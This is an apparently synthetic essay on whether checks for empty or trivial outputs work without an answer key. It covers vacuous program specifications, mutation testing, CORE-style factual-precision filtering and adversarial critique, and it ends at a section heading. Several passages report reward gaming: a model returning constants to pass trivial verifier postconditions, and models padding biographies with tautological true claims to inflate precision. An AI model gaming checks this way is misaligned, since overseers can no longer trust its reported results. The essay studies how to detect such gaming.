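# Whether reference-free informativeness checks extend beyond formal and executable domains

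## How informativeness is checked when outputs can be run or proved

Automated checking uses software to decide whether a piece of work meets a stated requirement. A compiler rejects programs that break the rules of a language, a test suite runs a program on sample inputs, and a proof checker checks a proof line by line. These tools matter more now that language models write more programs and proofs than people can read. Developers also use them to train models, by rewarding the outputs that pass.

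An output can pass a check and still be nearly worthless. For example, the forecast "it will rain tomorrow or it will not" is always true. An output is valid if it passes its check, for example because the proof goes through, the evidence supports the claim, or nobody finds an error. It is informative to the extent that it rules out relevant possibilities that were not already known to be false. A grader who has a trusted correct answer can judge both validity and informativeness by comparing the output with that answer. Often no such answer exists, so the grader needs a reference-free method, which works without a trusted answer but may still use other, unverified answers.

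Researchers who work on programs and proofs have several reference-free methods for detecting empty outputs. It is much less clear whether similar methods work on legal opinions, engineering designs or policy analyses, which nobody can run or prove. The formal cases are the place to start because we can see exactly what each method does there and what it depends on.

### Three specifications for one function

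Formal verification means proving that a program meets a written specification. A specification usually has a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which constrains the outputs. A verifier tries to prove that the program satisfies the postcondition on every input the precondition allows.

Take a function that receives a non-empty array of whole numbers and returns the largest. Here are three postconditions for it:

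- the empty specification: "true", which any result satisfies;
- the upper-bound specification: the result is at least every element;
- the full specification: the result is at least every element, and the result is an element.

All three specifications are valid because a correct program satisfies each of them. For the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the empty specification permits any whole number, the upper-bound specification permits 5 or any larger whole number, and the full specification permits only 5.

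Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, use the same function and describe a practical problem with weak specifications. Verifiers check one function at a time, so when one function calls another, the proof relies on the called function's specification and ignores its code. A programmer who needs the returned value to be in the array cannot prove this from the upper-bound specification, even though the code is correct. Huang and colleagues treat a program and a specification as two sets of input-output pairs. The specification is sound if it contains every pair the program can produce, and complete if it contains no others. Verification establishes only soundness, and an empty specification is sound for any program because it contains every possible pair.

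Verifiers often accept empty specifications. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) collected 14,936 verifier-accepted specifications of Java methods, produced by language models and older tools. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of that group contained no specification at all, just the original program. A specification can also be empty because its precondition excludes every valid input, so the postcondition never applies. Houdini, an older template-based tool, had the highest acceptance rate in the study, at 94.2% on one benchmark, but 90.7% of its accepted specifications that had a postcondition were empty in this way.

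Training can worsen this problem because the model learns to produce whatever passes. Under the empty specification above, for example, a maximum function that always returns 0 would pass verification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training tasks with trivial postconditions, on which the model earned full reward from the verifier by writing programs that return a constant.

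### Ordering by entailment

Specification A is stronger than specification B if A implies B and B does not imply A. The full specification implies the upper-bound one, which implies the empty one. A single input-output pair is enough to show that the reverse implication fails. For the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the output 100 satisfies the upper-bound specification but violates the full one, and the output 3 satisfies the empty specification but violates the upper-bound one. This establishes the order of all three specifications without requiring the correct output, 5.

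Some pairs of specifications can't be ordered because neither implies the other. For example, "the result is an element" alone permits 3 and forbids 100, while the upper-bound specification permits 100 and forbids 3.

*Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that makes this comparison for specifications of C functions. It compares the sets of input-output pairs that two specifications permit, then returns one of four verdicts (equivalent, the first strictly tighter, the second strictly tighter, or incomparable), with counterexamples as evidence. A specification permits any output for inputs outside its precondition, so narrowing the precondition makes the specification weaker, and a precondition that no input satisfies makes it equivalent to "true". Houdini's accepted specifications would not look strong under this comparison.

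They used the tool to test whether it helps to strengthen a specification beyond what the calling code needs. It mostly did not. For the three language models they tried, the tool rated the original and strengthened versions equivalent in 18 of 20, 13 of 15 and 14 of 18 of the cases it could compare. Ordering statements by entailment requires software that can decide whether one implies the other. A solver can usually do this for comparisons between whole numbers, but no general procedure decides whether two programs agree on every input, and tools in this area sometimes return no verdict. The statements must also be in a formal language, although *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) shows that a solver can rank different formal readings of one natural-language rule.

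### Searching for a second program

An ordering cannot be used when there is only one specification. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a single specification allows more than one behaviour. Let P be the precondition and Q the postcondition, and let A(x) be the set of outputs y for which Q(x, y) holds. The specification is strong if A(x) has exactly one member for every input x that P allows, and weak if A(x) has more than one member for some such x.

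A proof that a specification is weak consists of a second program that the verifier accepts against the same specification and an input on which the two programs return different outputs. For the upper-bound specification, the second program can compute the maximum and add 1. The verifier accepts it, and on [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] it returns 6 where the original returns 5, which anyone can confirm by running both programs.

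DafnyCert instead tries to prove that the specification is strong. It writes a short piece of code that calls the function twice on the same input, then uses the verifier to try to prove the two results, r and s, equal from the specification alone. The full specification requires the result to be an element of the input and at least as large as every element. Since s is an element, r is at least s, and by the same reasoning s is at least r. The two results are therefore equal, so the specification allows only one output for each input.

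DafnyCert finds its second programs by making small changes to the original, and it generates random inputs that satisfy the precondition. In one case, the original program computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. A public benchmark had labelled its specification strong, but the postcondition required only that the answer not be negative. DafnyCert replaced the whole program with "return 0", and the verifier accepted it, even though the original returns 462 for a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

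Silva and colleagues produced certificates of this kind for 3,910 verified methods and found that 3,323 of the specifications were weak. On one benchmark, where a language model was told to write one strong and one weak specification per problem, the certificates showed that 70.2% of the "strong" labels in files with a single method were wrong. Human labellers made the same mistake much less often. On a second benchmark, labelled by hand, the certificates disagreed with the labels for 20 of 218 methods, and in 19 of those people had called a weak specification strong. It seems hard to notice by eye what a specification leaves out.

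The problem also occurs outside benchmarks. Silva and colleagues cite an earlier study of IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification did not require it to execute each request exactly once. When the researchers in that study disabled the code that filters duplicate requests, the system still passed verification.

The search needs some way to run or evaluate cases. Silva and colleagues left out methods whose preconditions the compiler could not turn into a runtime test, and their definition covers only programs that always return the same output for the same input. The definition also assumes that a specification should allow only one output per input. But a function that returns the *position* of the largest element may correctly return either position when there is a tie, so a proof that its specification is weak would not be a criticism. This kind of counterexample search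 measures how much a specification excludes, not whether it excludes the right things. For example, "the result is at most every element, and the result is an element" counts as a strong specification even if the function is meant to return the maximum, although it describes the minimum.

### Counting rejected mutants

Mutation testing replaces the verdict with a number. The tester plants known faults and counts how many the specification detects. Huang and colleagues do this by running the program on an input, recording the output and then changing it. Four of their altered outputs for the maximum function give the following counts. (Their version of the function accepts empty arrays and returns −1 for them. The specifications are the three above, which place no requirement on the result for an empty array.)

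| Input | Recorded output | Planted output | Empty | Upper bound | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 (the sum) | permits | permits | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | permits | permits | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | permits | rejects | rejects |
| [ ] | −1 | 99 | permits | permits | permits |
| **Rejected** | | | **0 of 4** | **1 of 4** | **3 of 4** |

The last planted output shows that even the full specification determines the function only for non-empty arrays. The specification would need another clause to cover this version of the function.

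Misu and colleagues give a more careful definition, with separate scores for a specification that is wrong and one that is weak. Write ψ for the precondition and φ for the postcondition. Start from a set of pairs (i, o) that a known-correct program has produced, and make up to five wrong outputs o′ from each o. Then:

PostCorr = (pairs (i, o) that provably satisfy ψ ⇒ φ) ÷ (pairs (i, o) the verifier can decide)

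PostComp = (altered pairs (i, o′) that provably violate ψ ⇒ φ) ÷ (altered pairs the verifier can decide)

Post-correctness (PostCorr) is the share of correct outputs that the specification accepts, and post-completeness (PostComp) is the share of incorrect outputs that it rejects. For each pair, the verifier tries to prove the statement and, separately, its negation. If neither proof succeeds within 300 seconds, the pair is excluded, so that the prover's failure doesn't count for or against the specification.

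For whole numbers, the wrong outputs are values such as o ± 1, o ± 2 and 0. For the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], they are 3, 4, 6, 7 and 0. All three specifications have a PostCorr of 1. The empty specification has a PostComp of 0, the upper-bound specification scores 0.6 because it rejects three of the five wrong outputs (0, 3 and 4), and the full specification scores 1. The upper-bound specification scored 0.25 on the four faults in the table. The specifications rank the same way in both cases, but the scores are not comparable because they depend on the mutants used, so a mutation score means little unless the mutants are also reported.

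Of the accepted specifications in the study by Misu and colleagues, 65.2% reached a PostCorr of 0.75, 40.1% reached that level on PostComp, and 35.6% reached it on both. Better models narrow the gap but don't close it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running a 2026 model, produced verified specifications for 88% of the tasks on one benchmark, but specifications that reached both thresholds for only 60%. When the agent could see its scores while working, the 60% rose to 75%, measured on tests it had not seen. Two experienced Java programmers rated 100 specifications, and the combined threshold matched their judgement of adequacy on 67, which is useful agreement but far from enough to replace them.

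Huang and colleagues use the count as a training signal. Half of the maximum reward in SpecRL depends on the share of planted outputs that a specification rejects, and it is given only if the specification has passed the verifier. On a held-out benchmark, their largest model's average rejection rate rose from 18.2% to 24.3%, and the share of its outputs that verified nearly doubled, to 10.4%. In a smaller model, removing the reward for verification raised the rejection rate from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer specifications verified than before reinforcement learning began. A postcondition that forbids everything rejects every planted output, so informativeness is worth rewarding only among outputs that are already valid.

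One of their cases also suggests that having an answer key is not always better. For a function that searches a list for an item with a given name, the dataset's own reference specification rejected 2 of 8 planted outputs. A competing training method, which rewarded specifications for implying the reference, gave full marks to one that rejected 5 of 8, so a stricter specification could not have earned more. The model trained on planted outputs produced a specification that rejected all 8.

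Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, plant faults in the code instead of the outputs and apply a stricter standard. Their benchmark has 420 methods from 121 open-source projects, with an average of more than twenty faulty versions per method. A set of postconditions counts as correct if it holds whenever the original program runs through the project's tests, and as complete if it is correct and every faulty version violates it. GPT-5 was correct on 48.3% of attempts and complete on 25.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was correct more often, at 62.9%, but complete less often, at 20.7%. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones would presumably score higher. In 78% of the 50 omissions that Zhang and Zhai examined, the postconditions, like the upper-bound specification, constrained the return value too loosely, for instance by giving only its type or a broad range.

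These checks need mutants that are wrong, and changing code does not guarantee that. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) introduced a score that counts the faulty programs on which verification fails. Misu and colleagues examined it on a method with 33 mutants. An exact postcondition scored 0.94 because two of the mutants behaved like the original. The empty specification scored 0.09 because the verifier failed on some mutants for reasons unrelated to the specification. Still, on the 55 specifications where both measures applied, the score correlated with human ratings of completeness more strongly than PostComp did (0.72 against 0.45).

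More fundamentally, mutation testing depends on the original program, because a planted output counts as wrong if the program did not produce it. Suppose a programmer wrote a maximum function that mistakenly returns the last element. On [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] it would return the right answer. On [5, 1, 4] the recorded output would be 4, the correct answer 5 could appear among the planted faults, and the specification "the result is the last element" would get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, calling soundness and completeness "program-relative notions". Le-Cong and colleagues addressed it by starting with 966 programs, keeping the 824 that passed the available tests, and then inspecting those by hand, which left 700. Mutation testing therefore needs no answer key for the specification, but it treats the existing program as correct, so someone must check the program first.

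### Choosing among rivals

The remaining method compares an output with other, uncertified answers to the same question. *KaPilot* (2026) applies it to specifications for Rust programs. A language model proposes several candidates, and the tool discards those that fail verification or are vacuous. It then looks for the weakest precondition and the strongest postcondition among the rest. These may come from different candidates, so the tool combines them and verifies the result.

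Combining candidate specifications can produce one that is more informative than any of them. Suppose three attempts to specify the maximum function yield "true", "the result is at least every element" and "the result is an element". The first is less informative than either of the others, neither of which implies the other. The conjunction of those two verifies and is the full specification.

The three attempts can be compared for strength only because they concern the same function and the same variables, so a solver can tell which implies which. The result also depends on which attempts are compared. If all three had been "true", the weakest postcondition, "true" would have won. Preferring the stronger candidate is safe only because the verifier has already removed the false ones. The strongest postcondition is "false", which implies everything. Where no reliable check of validity comes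 first, a rule that favours stronger statements rewards overclaiming.

### A memo that nobody can run

Now consider an invented policy memo. A city is thinking of charging drivers who enter its centre, and an analyst might write any of the following about the charge:

- it "can affect traffic";
- it "will cut traffic";
- it "will cut weekday car entries by at least 15% within twelve months".

After a year, weekday car entries might have risen by 3%, or fallen by 4%, 11% or 20%. "Can affect traffic" is compatible with all four results. "Will cut traffic" excludes the rise, if car entries are the measure of traffic. The 15% claim excludes everything except the 20% fall. This comparison is much like the table of mutants, with claims in place of specifications, but it has no column of recorded outputs. When the analyst writes the memo, there is no program to run on the city, so nobody knows which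 of the four results are wrong.

New York's results suggest what such a column might later contain. According to the MTA, which runs the city's public transport, 11% fewer vehicles entered the charging zone in the scheme's first year. A New York version of "will cut traffic" would have been correct. The claim of at least 15% would have been wrong on that figure, although the figure covers all vehicles and the claim covers cars on weekdays. The specifications of the maximum function were all valid, so the strongest was the best, but making a claim in the memo stronger also makes it more likely to be wrong.

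The claims are also less strictly ordered. The 15% claim implies "will cut traffic" only if increases in deliveries, taxis and weekend trips do not offset the reduction. Policy statements can be ordered logically, but only after someone defines their terms. Informativeness also depends on what the reader already knows, an issue that did not arise with the array. If every earlier charge of this sort has reduced traffic, a council learns little from being told that the next one will, even if the claim excludes many possible results.

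Statements like "can affect traffic" are easy to find in professional use. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, studied online tools that tell developers what the European Union's AI law requires of them. They ran six scenarios through eight questionnaire-based tools and collected 48 reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained at least one of 213 hedging expressions, and the averages for individual tools ranged from 34% to 92%. Comparable rates in the collections of text that linguists use to study hedging are between 13% and 23%. Tao and colleagues offer those figures only as a sense of scale, since much of that text is scientific and serves other purposes.

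One report included a warning that obligations for high-risk systems "may apply directly or indirectly", but no explanation of how the reader could find out whether they did. Of the 220 sentences containing words such as "must", "should" or "need", 168 were not instructions that a reader could carry out, and most of those restated a legal duty. If stating a duty counts as guidance, only 15% of the sentences fail. As with the postconditions, nearly all of this uninformative text could still be true, because a tool that reports that obligations may apply is seldom wrong.

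Counting hedges is a crude test of emptiness because some uncertainty is real, and a tool that lacks a relevant fact should report that. Tao and colleagues suggest that a better report would give its present conclusion, name the missing fact and explain how the answer would change once the user supplied it. Removing hedges also doesn't make a sentence informative. A hedge counter would score "The charge will influence traffic" above "weekday car entries will probably fall by 15 to 20%", although the first excludes almost nothing and the second gives a council much more information. Planting flaws in prose, as testers plant mutants in code, could expose such an evaluator's mistakes, but somebody would have to know that each flaw made the text worse.

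## The case that the checks carry over to prose

On one view, specifications and memos differ only in degree. The methods for programs used only part of what a formal language offers. Ordering specifications required telling whether one statement implies another, mutation testing and rival comparison required a stock of alternatives, and every method had to recognise defects. Language models can provide rough versions of all three for prose. They can judge whether one sentence implies another, write any number of alternative claims and compare a claim with published sources. They will make mistakes, but the formal tools were imperfect too. Some returned no verdict, and some counted harmless mutants as faults.

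The best evidence that these checks carry over to prose comes from research on factual accuracy, where a score that measured only validity was easy to inflate.

### Repeating what nobody doubts

Researchers often measure the accuracy of a long text by its factual precision, the share of its claims that a source such as Wikipedia supports. A language model splits the text into short subclaims, and a second step checks each one against the source. FActScore is a widely used version of this measure for biographies.

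Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that a text can score highly on factual precision while saying very little. They prompted a chatbot for something "tautological, obviously true and easily verifiable" about the footballer Adil Rami, repeated in different words. It answered that Rami is a professional football player, is part of a squad and plays in a league. They then trained an open language model, Mistral 7B, to write whole biographies out of statements such as "Adil Rami has certain abilities". These biographies had a factual precision of 83.0%, compared with 54.0% for the same model's normal biographies.

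Trivial statements can also hide errors. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported facts in a set of biographies and then added trivial sentences. With enough trivial sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

### How CORE chooses what to check

CORE is a filter that sits between the splitting and the checking. It keeps some of the subclaims, and only those count towards the score. Let xᵢ be 1 if CORE keeps subclaim i and 0 if it does not, and let wᵢ be the subclaim's weight. CORE picks the set that maximises the total weight, Σ wᵢxᵢ, under two constraints:

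- xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever subclaim i implies subclaim j or the reverse, so a text gets credit for each point only once;
- Σ pᵢxᵢ ≤ 0, where pᵢ is p − 1 if the original sentence implies subclaim i, and p if it does not.

The second constraint guards against bad splitting by requiring that at least a fraction p of the kept subclaims follow from the text.

The weight of a claim c is its surprise, given a list H of background facts:

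w(c) = −log P(c | H)

A claim that is certain given the background facts H has a weight of 0, and the weight rises as the claim becomes less likely. For biographies, H has nine entries, including "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous". Jiang and colleagues estimate the probability with a model trained to estimate how likely one sentence is given another. They compute a weight for each background fact separately and use the smallest. They can also subtract a small constant from every weight, which makes the weights of obvious claims negative so that the filter drops those claims.

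The congestion-charge memo shows how the parts work together. Suppose it defines traffic as weekday car entries and makes the five claims below. The only evidence is a similar scheme elsewhere, which cut car entries by 11% and covered its costs, and the checker accepts this as support. The probabilities are invented, the logarithms are natural and the constant is 0.05.

| Subclaim | Probability given background | Weight | Supported | Kept |
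|---|---|---|---|---|
| The charge can affect traffic | 0.99 | −0.04 | yes | no |
| Traffic may respond to the charge | 0.99 | −0.04 | yes | no |
| The charge will cut traffic | 0.80 | 0.17 | yes | no |
| The charge will cut weekday car entries by at least 15% within twelve months | 0.20 | 1.56 | no | yes |
| The charge will raise more than it costs to run | 0.70 | 0.31 | yes | yes |

The first four claims form a chain in which the 15% claim implies the other three, so CORE can keep only one of them. It keeps the 15% claim along with the revenue claim, for a total weight of 1.87. Keeping "will cut traffic" instead of the 15% claim would give a total of 0.48. If every claim had the same weight, CORE could just as well have kept "can affect traffic".

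The memo's ordinary factual precision is 4 out of 5, or 80%. With CORE it is 1 out of 2, because the claim that carried most of the information failed. CORE also addresses a problem seen with rival specifications, where preferring the stronger candidate is safe only after a verifier has removed the false ones. CORE selects strong claims before checking them, but exaggeration isn't rewarded because a strong claim that fails lowers the score.

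CORE still rewards caution, however, because it uses surprise to choose which claims to keep but then counts each kept claim equally. If the analyst deleted the 15% claim, CORE would keep "will cut traffic" and the memo would score 100%. A memo that claimed a cut of at least 10% would also score 100%, although it would give the council more information. CORE can detect that a text is nearly empty, but it doesn't rank other texts by how informative they are.

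### How well the filter works

Jiang and colleagues compared normal texts from Mistral 7B with texts from versions they had trained to be trivial or repetitive. These are some of the factual-precision scores:

| Subject | Filter | Normal | Trivial | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | none | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| | CORE | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% |
| Geography | none | 79.9% | 86.7% | 84.9% |
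| | CORE | 78.3% | 53.7% | 32.7% |
| Medicine | none | 83.4% | 83.6% | 87.3% |
| | CORE | 71.3% | 4.2% | 1.8% |

CORE reverses the ranking in all three subjects, and in two of them it barely changes the score of normal text. This is good evidence that a check for emptiness can work on prose without an answer key. But the test was fairly easy, because the background list for biographies includes "X breathes", "X exists" and "X has some abilities", and the trivial biographies consist largely of sentences like these. An analyst who wanted to write an empty memo would choose less obvious phrases. Jiang and colleagues claim only that CORE makes such scores harder to game, and they did not test it on arguments or recommendations.

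Factual precision can also be inflated in a different way. In the later paper *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to maximise factual precision. Precision rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a language model used as a judge preferred the new answers to the old ones only 43.5% of the time. When they also rewarded the number of supported facts, precision reached 74.5% and the preference rate fell to 36.9%. In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by identifying him as an immigration attorney and then listing correct facts about immigration law.

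Surprise alone would not remove off-topic facts about immigration law, because they are not obvious from "X is a person". CORE has an optional relevance test that sets the weight of off-topic sentences to zero. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues instead added a reward for answers that a judge preferred to the original model's, which raised the preference rate to 54.4% and kept precision at 68.1%.

These weaknesses persist. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) found that VeriScore, a successor to FActScore, still gives credit for true claims that are repeated or irrelevant. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more varied questions. Those figures are upper limits, because only 55% of the claims the relevance filter removed were in fact irrelevant. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) measures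 informativeness as the number of facts in an answer, whether correct or not, so twenty paraphrases of "Rami plays football" might score as very informative. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) is closer to CORE, since it rewards only the parts of an answer that are both correct and necessary.

### Weakening a claim until it holds

CORE scores a finished text, while a related group of methods edits the text by replacing doubtful claims with weaker ones. Each weaker claim should follow from the original, so these methods use the entailment ordering to choose a replacement, weakening the claim only as much as necessary.

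Earlier methods deleted doubtful claims, which brings back the problem of the empty specification. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that an answer with no claims left counts as fully factual. They found that the filtered answers were often empty or useless at strict settings. They therefore also report how many answers keep at least one claim and whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adopts similar measures for the same reason.

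Weakening a claim loses less than deleting it, but someone has to measure how much less. Researchers have done this in three ways.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, put each question to a small language model 100 times and group the answers. They start with the most common answer and add similar ones in steps. At each step, a second model writes a claim that covers the answers included so far and excludes the rest. If most answers to "When did Brexit happen?" were 2020, for instance, the method would add 2019 before 2016. The share of sampled answers that a claim covers measures how much specificity it has lost. This is a kind of rival comparison in which the rivals are the model's own alternative answers.

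Jiang, Liu and Van Durme then use questions with known answers to find how wide the claims must be to reach a target accuracy. The method needs an answer key to set the threshold, but not for new questions. On two sets of factual questions, accuracy rose as the claims became wider and stayed within the range the calibration predicted.

The grader does not penalise vague answers, so accuracy means little here without the measure of specificity. It is instructed to accept "Something" when the correct answer is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" when the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. The researchers also trained a model to do the rewriting in one step. At a cautious setting, this model replaced the claim that the cricketer Carl Rackemann played 10 One-Day Internationals with the claim that the number he played is a positive integer.

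**Counting the things a claim is true of.** Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, define the information in a claim c as

I(c) = 1 − log|E_c| ÷ log|E|

where E is the set of all things of the relevant type and E_c is the subset that fits the claim. Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores about 0.39, "born in England" about 0.28 and "is a person" 0.

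Their method prompts a model to write a series of vaguer versions of each doubtful claim, then keeps the most specific version for which the model's stated confidence is high enough. They compared this with deleting the claims by plotting the error rate against the information retained. Averaged over five models, the area under the curve was about 21% smaller than with deletion for biographies and 13% smaller for a broader set of questions, so the edited texts had fewer errors for the information they kept.

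This measure depends on a large set of comparable things. For the memo, E might be all existing congestion charges, of which there are few. If none of them had cut car entries by 15%, E_c would be empty and the formula would be undefined, even though a council would want to examine that sort of claim. Goren and colleagues don't suggest using the formula this way, and they write that one can't always define a meaningful measure of information outside factual text.

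*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assigns a fixed value to each outcome for a claim. Its system can keep the claim, replace it with one weaker version or omit it. A supported original claim earns 1 point, a supported weaker version earns 0.6 and an omitted claim earns 0. Any unsupported claim that remains loses 1 point.

The test covered 11,705 claims in answers to 2,280 factual prompts. The average score was 0.846 without editing, 0.902 when the system could only delete claims and 0.913 when it could also weaken them. The share of remaining claims that the evidence supported rose from 92.3% to 98.7%, and the edited answers kept 93.8% of the original specificity, if each weakened claim counts as 0.6 of a claim. These totals imply that the system deleted 620 claims and weakened only about 260, so most of the improvement came from deletion.

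The fixed value of 0.6 is also a problem, because it stays the same however much information a weaker version loses. Suppose the probabilities in the memo table are the chances that the evidence will support each claim. The 15% claim then has an expected score of 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. Replacing it with "will cut traffic" gives 0.6 × 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.28, and replacing it with "can affect traffic" gives 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.58, so the emptiest version scores highest. A value based on surprise would avoid this, since "can affect traffic" would score almost nothing. Huang, Xu and colleagues warn more generally that vagueness could make weak systems look trustworthy, and they recommend reporting accuracy and retained specificity together.

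### Entailment that a model has to judge

A solver can prove that one specification implies another, but the prose methods rely on a model to judge whether one sentence implies another, and the model can be wrong.

Entailment models seem to be good enough for simple factual claims. Jiang and colleagues computed CORE scores with three different entailment models, and the results correlated at 0.98 or above. That shows consistency more than correctness, because the three models were trained on some of the same datasets and may share mistakes. Chen, Chen and colleagues offer more direct support. In their tests, small entailment models identified which claims a reference text supported at least as well as larger language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

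The memo is harder because its claims can't be ordered until someone defines "traffic". An entailment model will still classify them without a definition, and if it is wrong, CORE may drop a claim that makes a separate point. The ladders of weaker claims have the same problem. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme acknowledge that their prompts do not guarantee that each wider claim follows from the narrower one.

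### Surprising claims that nobody needs

Surprise measures how unlikely a claim is, and many unlikely claims are useless. "The payment signs will use white letters on a purple background" might have a probability of 0.05 given the background facts. Its weight before the deduction would be 3.0, nearly twice that of the 15% claim. CORE would keep this claim because it neither implies nor follows from anything else in the memo. If an analyst added nine true details of this kind to a memo whose one important claim is false, the memo would score 90%.

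A relevance test should catch the signs, but the difficulty then becomes deciding what the council needs to know. A language model's opinion on that is harder to check than its opinion on whether Rami plays football.

CORE's background list for biographies describes what is true of almost any famous person, rather than what a particular reader already knows. Users can address this by writing their own list. A council, for example, could list the findings of every earlier report on the charge, so that a new memo would lose credit for repeating them. This check would be useful, and the council could run it without knowing what the charge will do.

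### Claims that no source contains

All of these tests of validity compare a claim with something already known, such as an encyclopaedia, search results or a set of questions with answers. This works for a footballer's career but less well when the sources are incomplete, because the checker gives the same mark to a false claim and to a true one it can't find support for. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims. Where both agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Precision fell by about twenty points when the team checked the same biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results.

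This problem is worse for a policy memo. No source states what the charge will do in a city that has not introduced it, and no encyclopaedia could confirm that "the council should adopt the charge". Splitting the memo into subclaims also discards the reasoning that connects them. Every statement about other cities could be accurate while the inference to this one fails, perhaps because those cities opened new rail lines in the year they introduced the charge.

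The two things that the methods are supposed to measure also conflict. A claim counts as supported if the sources already contain it, but it is informative only if the reader doesn't already know it. The conflict is mild for biographies, because readers have not memorised Wikipedia, but serious for analysis. If an analyst combines several findings into a conclusion that nobody has published, a system that weakens claims until the sources support them will tend to remove that conclusion and leave the findings. Most of a memo consists of ordinary facts about prices, dates and past results, and these methods can check whether those facts are accurate and worth stating, but the council commissioned the memo for the conclusion.

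## The case that other tests can do the same work

On a second view, most of this is right, including that no solver can rank the council's options and no source contains the conclusion. But the formal methods were meant to expose outputs that could not have been wrong. People can test prose for the same fault in other ways, since critics can challenge it and later events can contradict it.

The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that a scientific theory rules out certain observations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper*, he thought evidence was easy to find for almost any theory, and counted it as support only if it came from a risky prediction. Einstein's theory predicted that light bends towards massive bodies, which seemed very unlikely under the physics of the day, and the theory would have failed if light did not bend. Popper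 complained that psychoanalysis, by contrast, could accommodate any human behaviour.

### Errors that can be checked locally

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, turn this idea into a procedure for comparing language models. They expect models to produce answers that nobody can grade, because no trusted answer exists and no person can follow the whole solution. A mathematician may be unable to confirm that a fifty-page proof is correct, but can often check one alleged mistake by reading a few lines.

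They call the evidence for such a mistake a witness. Examples are a counterexample to a lemma, a failing test case, and a contradiction between two steps. A domain is *witness-admitting* if its wrong answers have witnesses that someone can check using only a short excerpt of the answer.

The procedure relies on adversarial critique, in which a critic gains by finding errors. The critic must supply a witness with every claim of error. A verifier, which may be a person or a model, then spends a limited budget of effort on the witness and upholds the claim, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. Critics can make three kinds of claim:

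- **incorrectness:** the answer contains a specific error;
- **ill-posedness:** the question is defective, for example because it has two readings that lead to different answers;
- **obscurity:** nobody can check the answer within the budget, because it leaves a term undefined or asserts a major step without justification.

An answer is *critique-resilient* if, within a given budget, a given set of critics produces no claim of incorrectness or obscurity that a given verifier upholds. This definition replaces the answer key. Marro and colleagues require a verifier that never upholds a bad witness, so an upheld incorrectness claim proves that the answer is wrong, while survival proves only that these critics established no fault within the budget.

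The value of survival therefore depends on how good the critics are. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarises the philosopher Deborah Mayo's condition that passing a test supports a claim if the test would probably have detected a flaw. Suppose half of all memos contain a serious error and the verifier makes no mistakes. If critics find a share d of the errors, then (1 − d) ÷ (2 − d) of the surviving memos are wrong. That is 9% if critics find nine errors in ten, and 44% if they find two in ten. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that do research, and calls for both independent replication and targeted attempts at refutation.

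### A contest without an answer key

In the first of the protocol's two stages, one model writes a question and an answer, and every other model may challenge either. A single upheld challenge removes the question from the contest, which stops the questioner from winning with nonsense or with a problem it cannot solve.

In the second stage, another model answers the question, and the questioner either accepts the answer or attacks it. After an attack, the two models may debate for up to five turns each. A panel of models that took no part then votes on the claim. A unanimous vote is final; otherwise, people rule on that claim alone. The answerer wins if its answer survives. The questioner wins if the answerer gives no answer or if an attack succeeds, and unresolved disputes don't count.

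Marro and colleagues convert the wins and losses into rankings with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of estimating the strength of players from the results of their games:

P(answer survives) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

Here β is the strength of the answerer, α is the strength of the questioner and δ is how much harder this question is than the questioner's usual ones. If β − α − δ is 0, the answer has a 50% chance of surviving, and if it is 2, the chance is 88%. Nobody has to label the questions by difficulty, because fitting the model to the results gives an estimate of δ.

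The score α combines two skills, writing hard questions and spotting errors. Marro and colleagues considered separating them but found that they could not do so from the results. When an answer survives, either the question was easy or the critic missed a mistake, and the outcome looks the same in both cases. A memo could also survive because it contained nothing to attack.

### Eight models on mathematics

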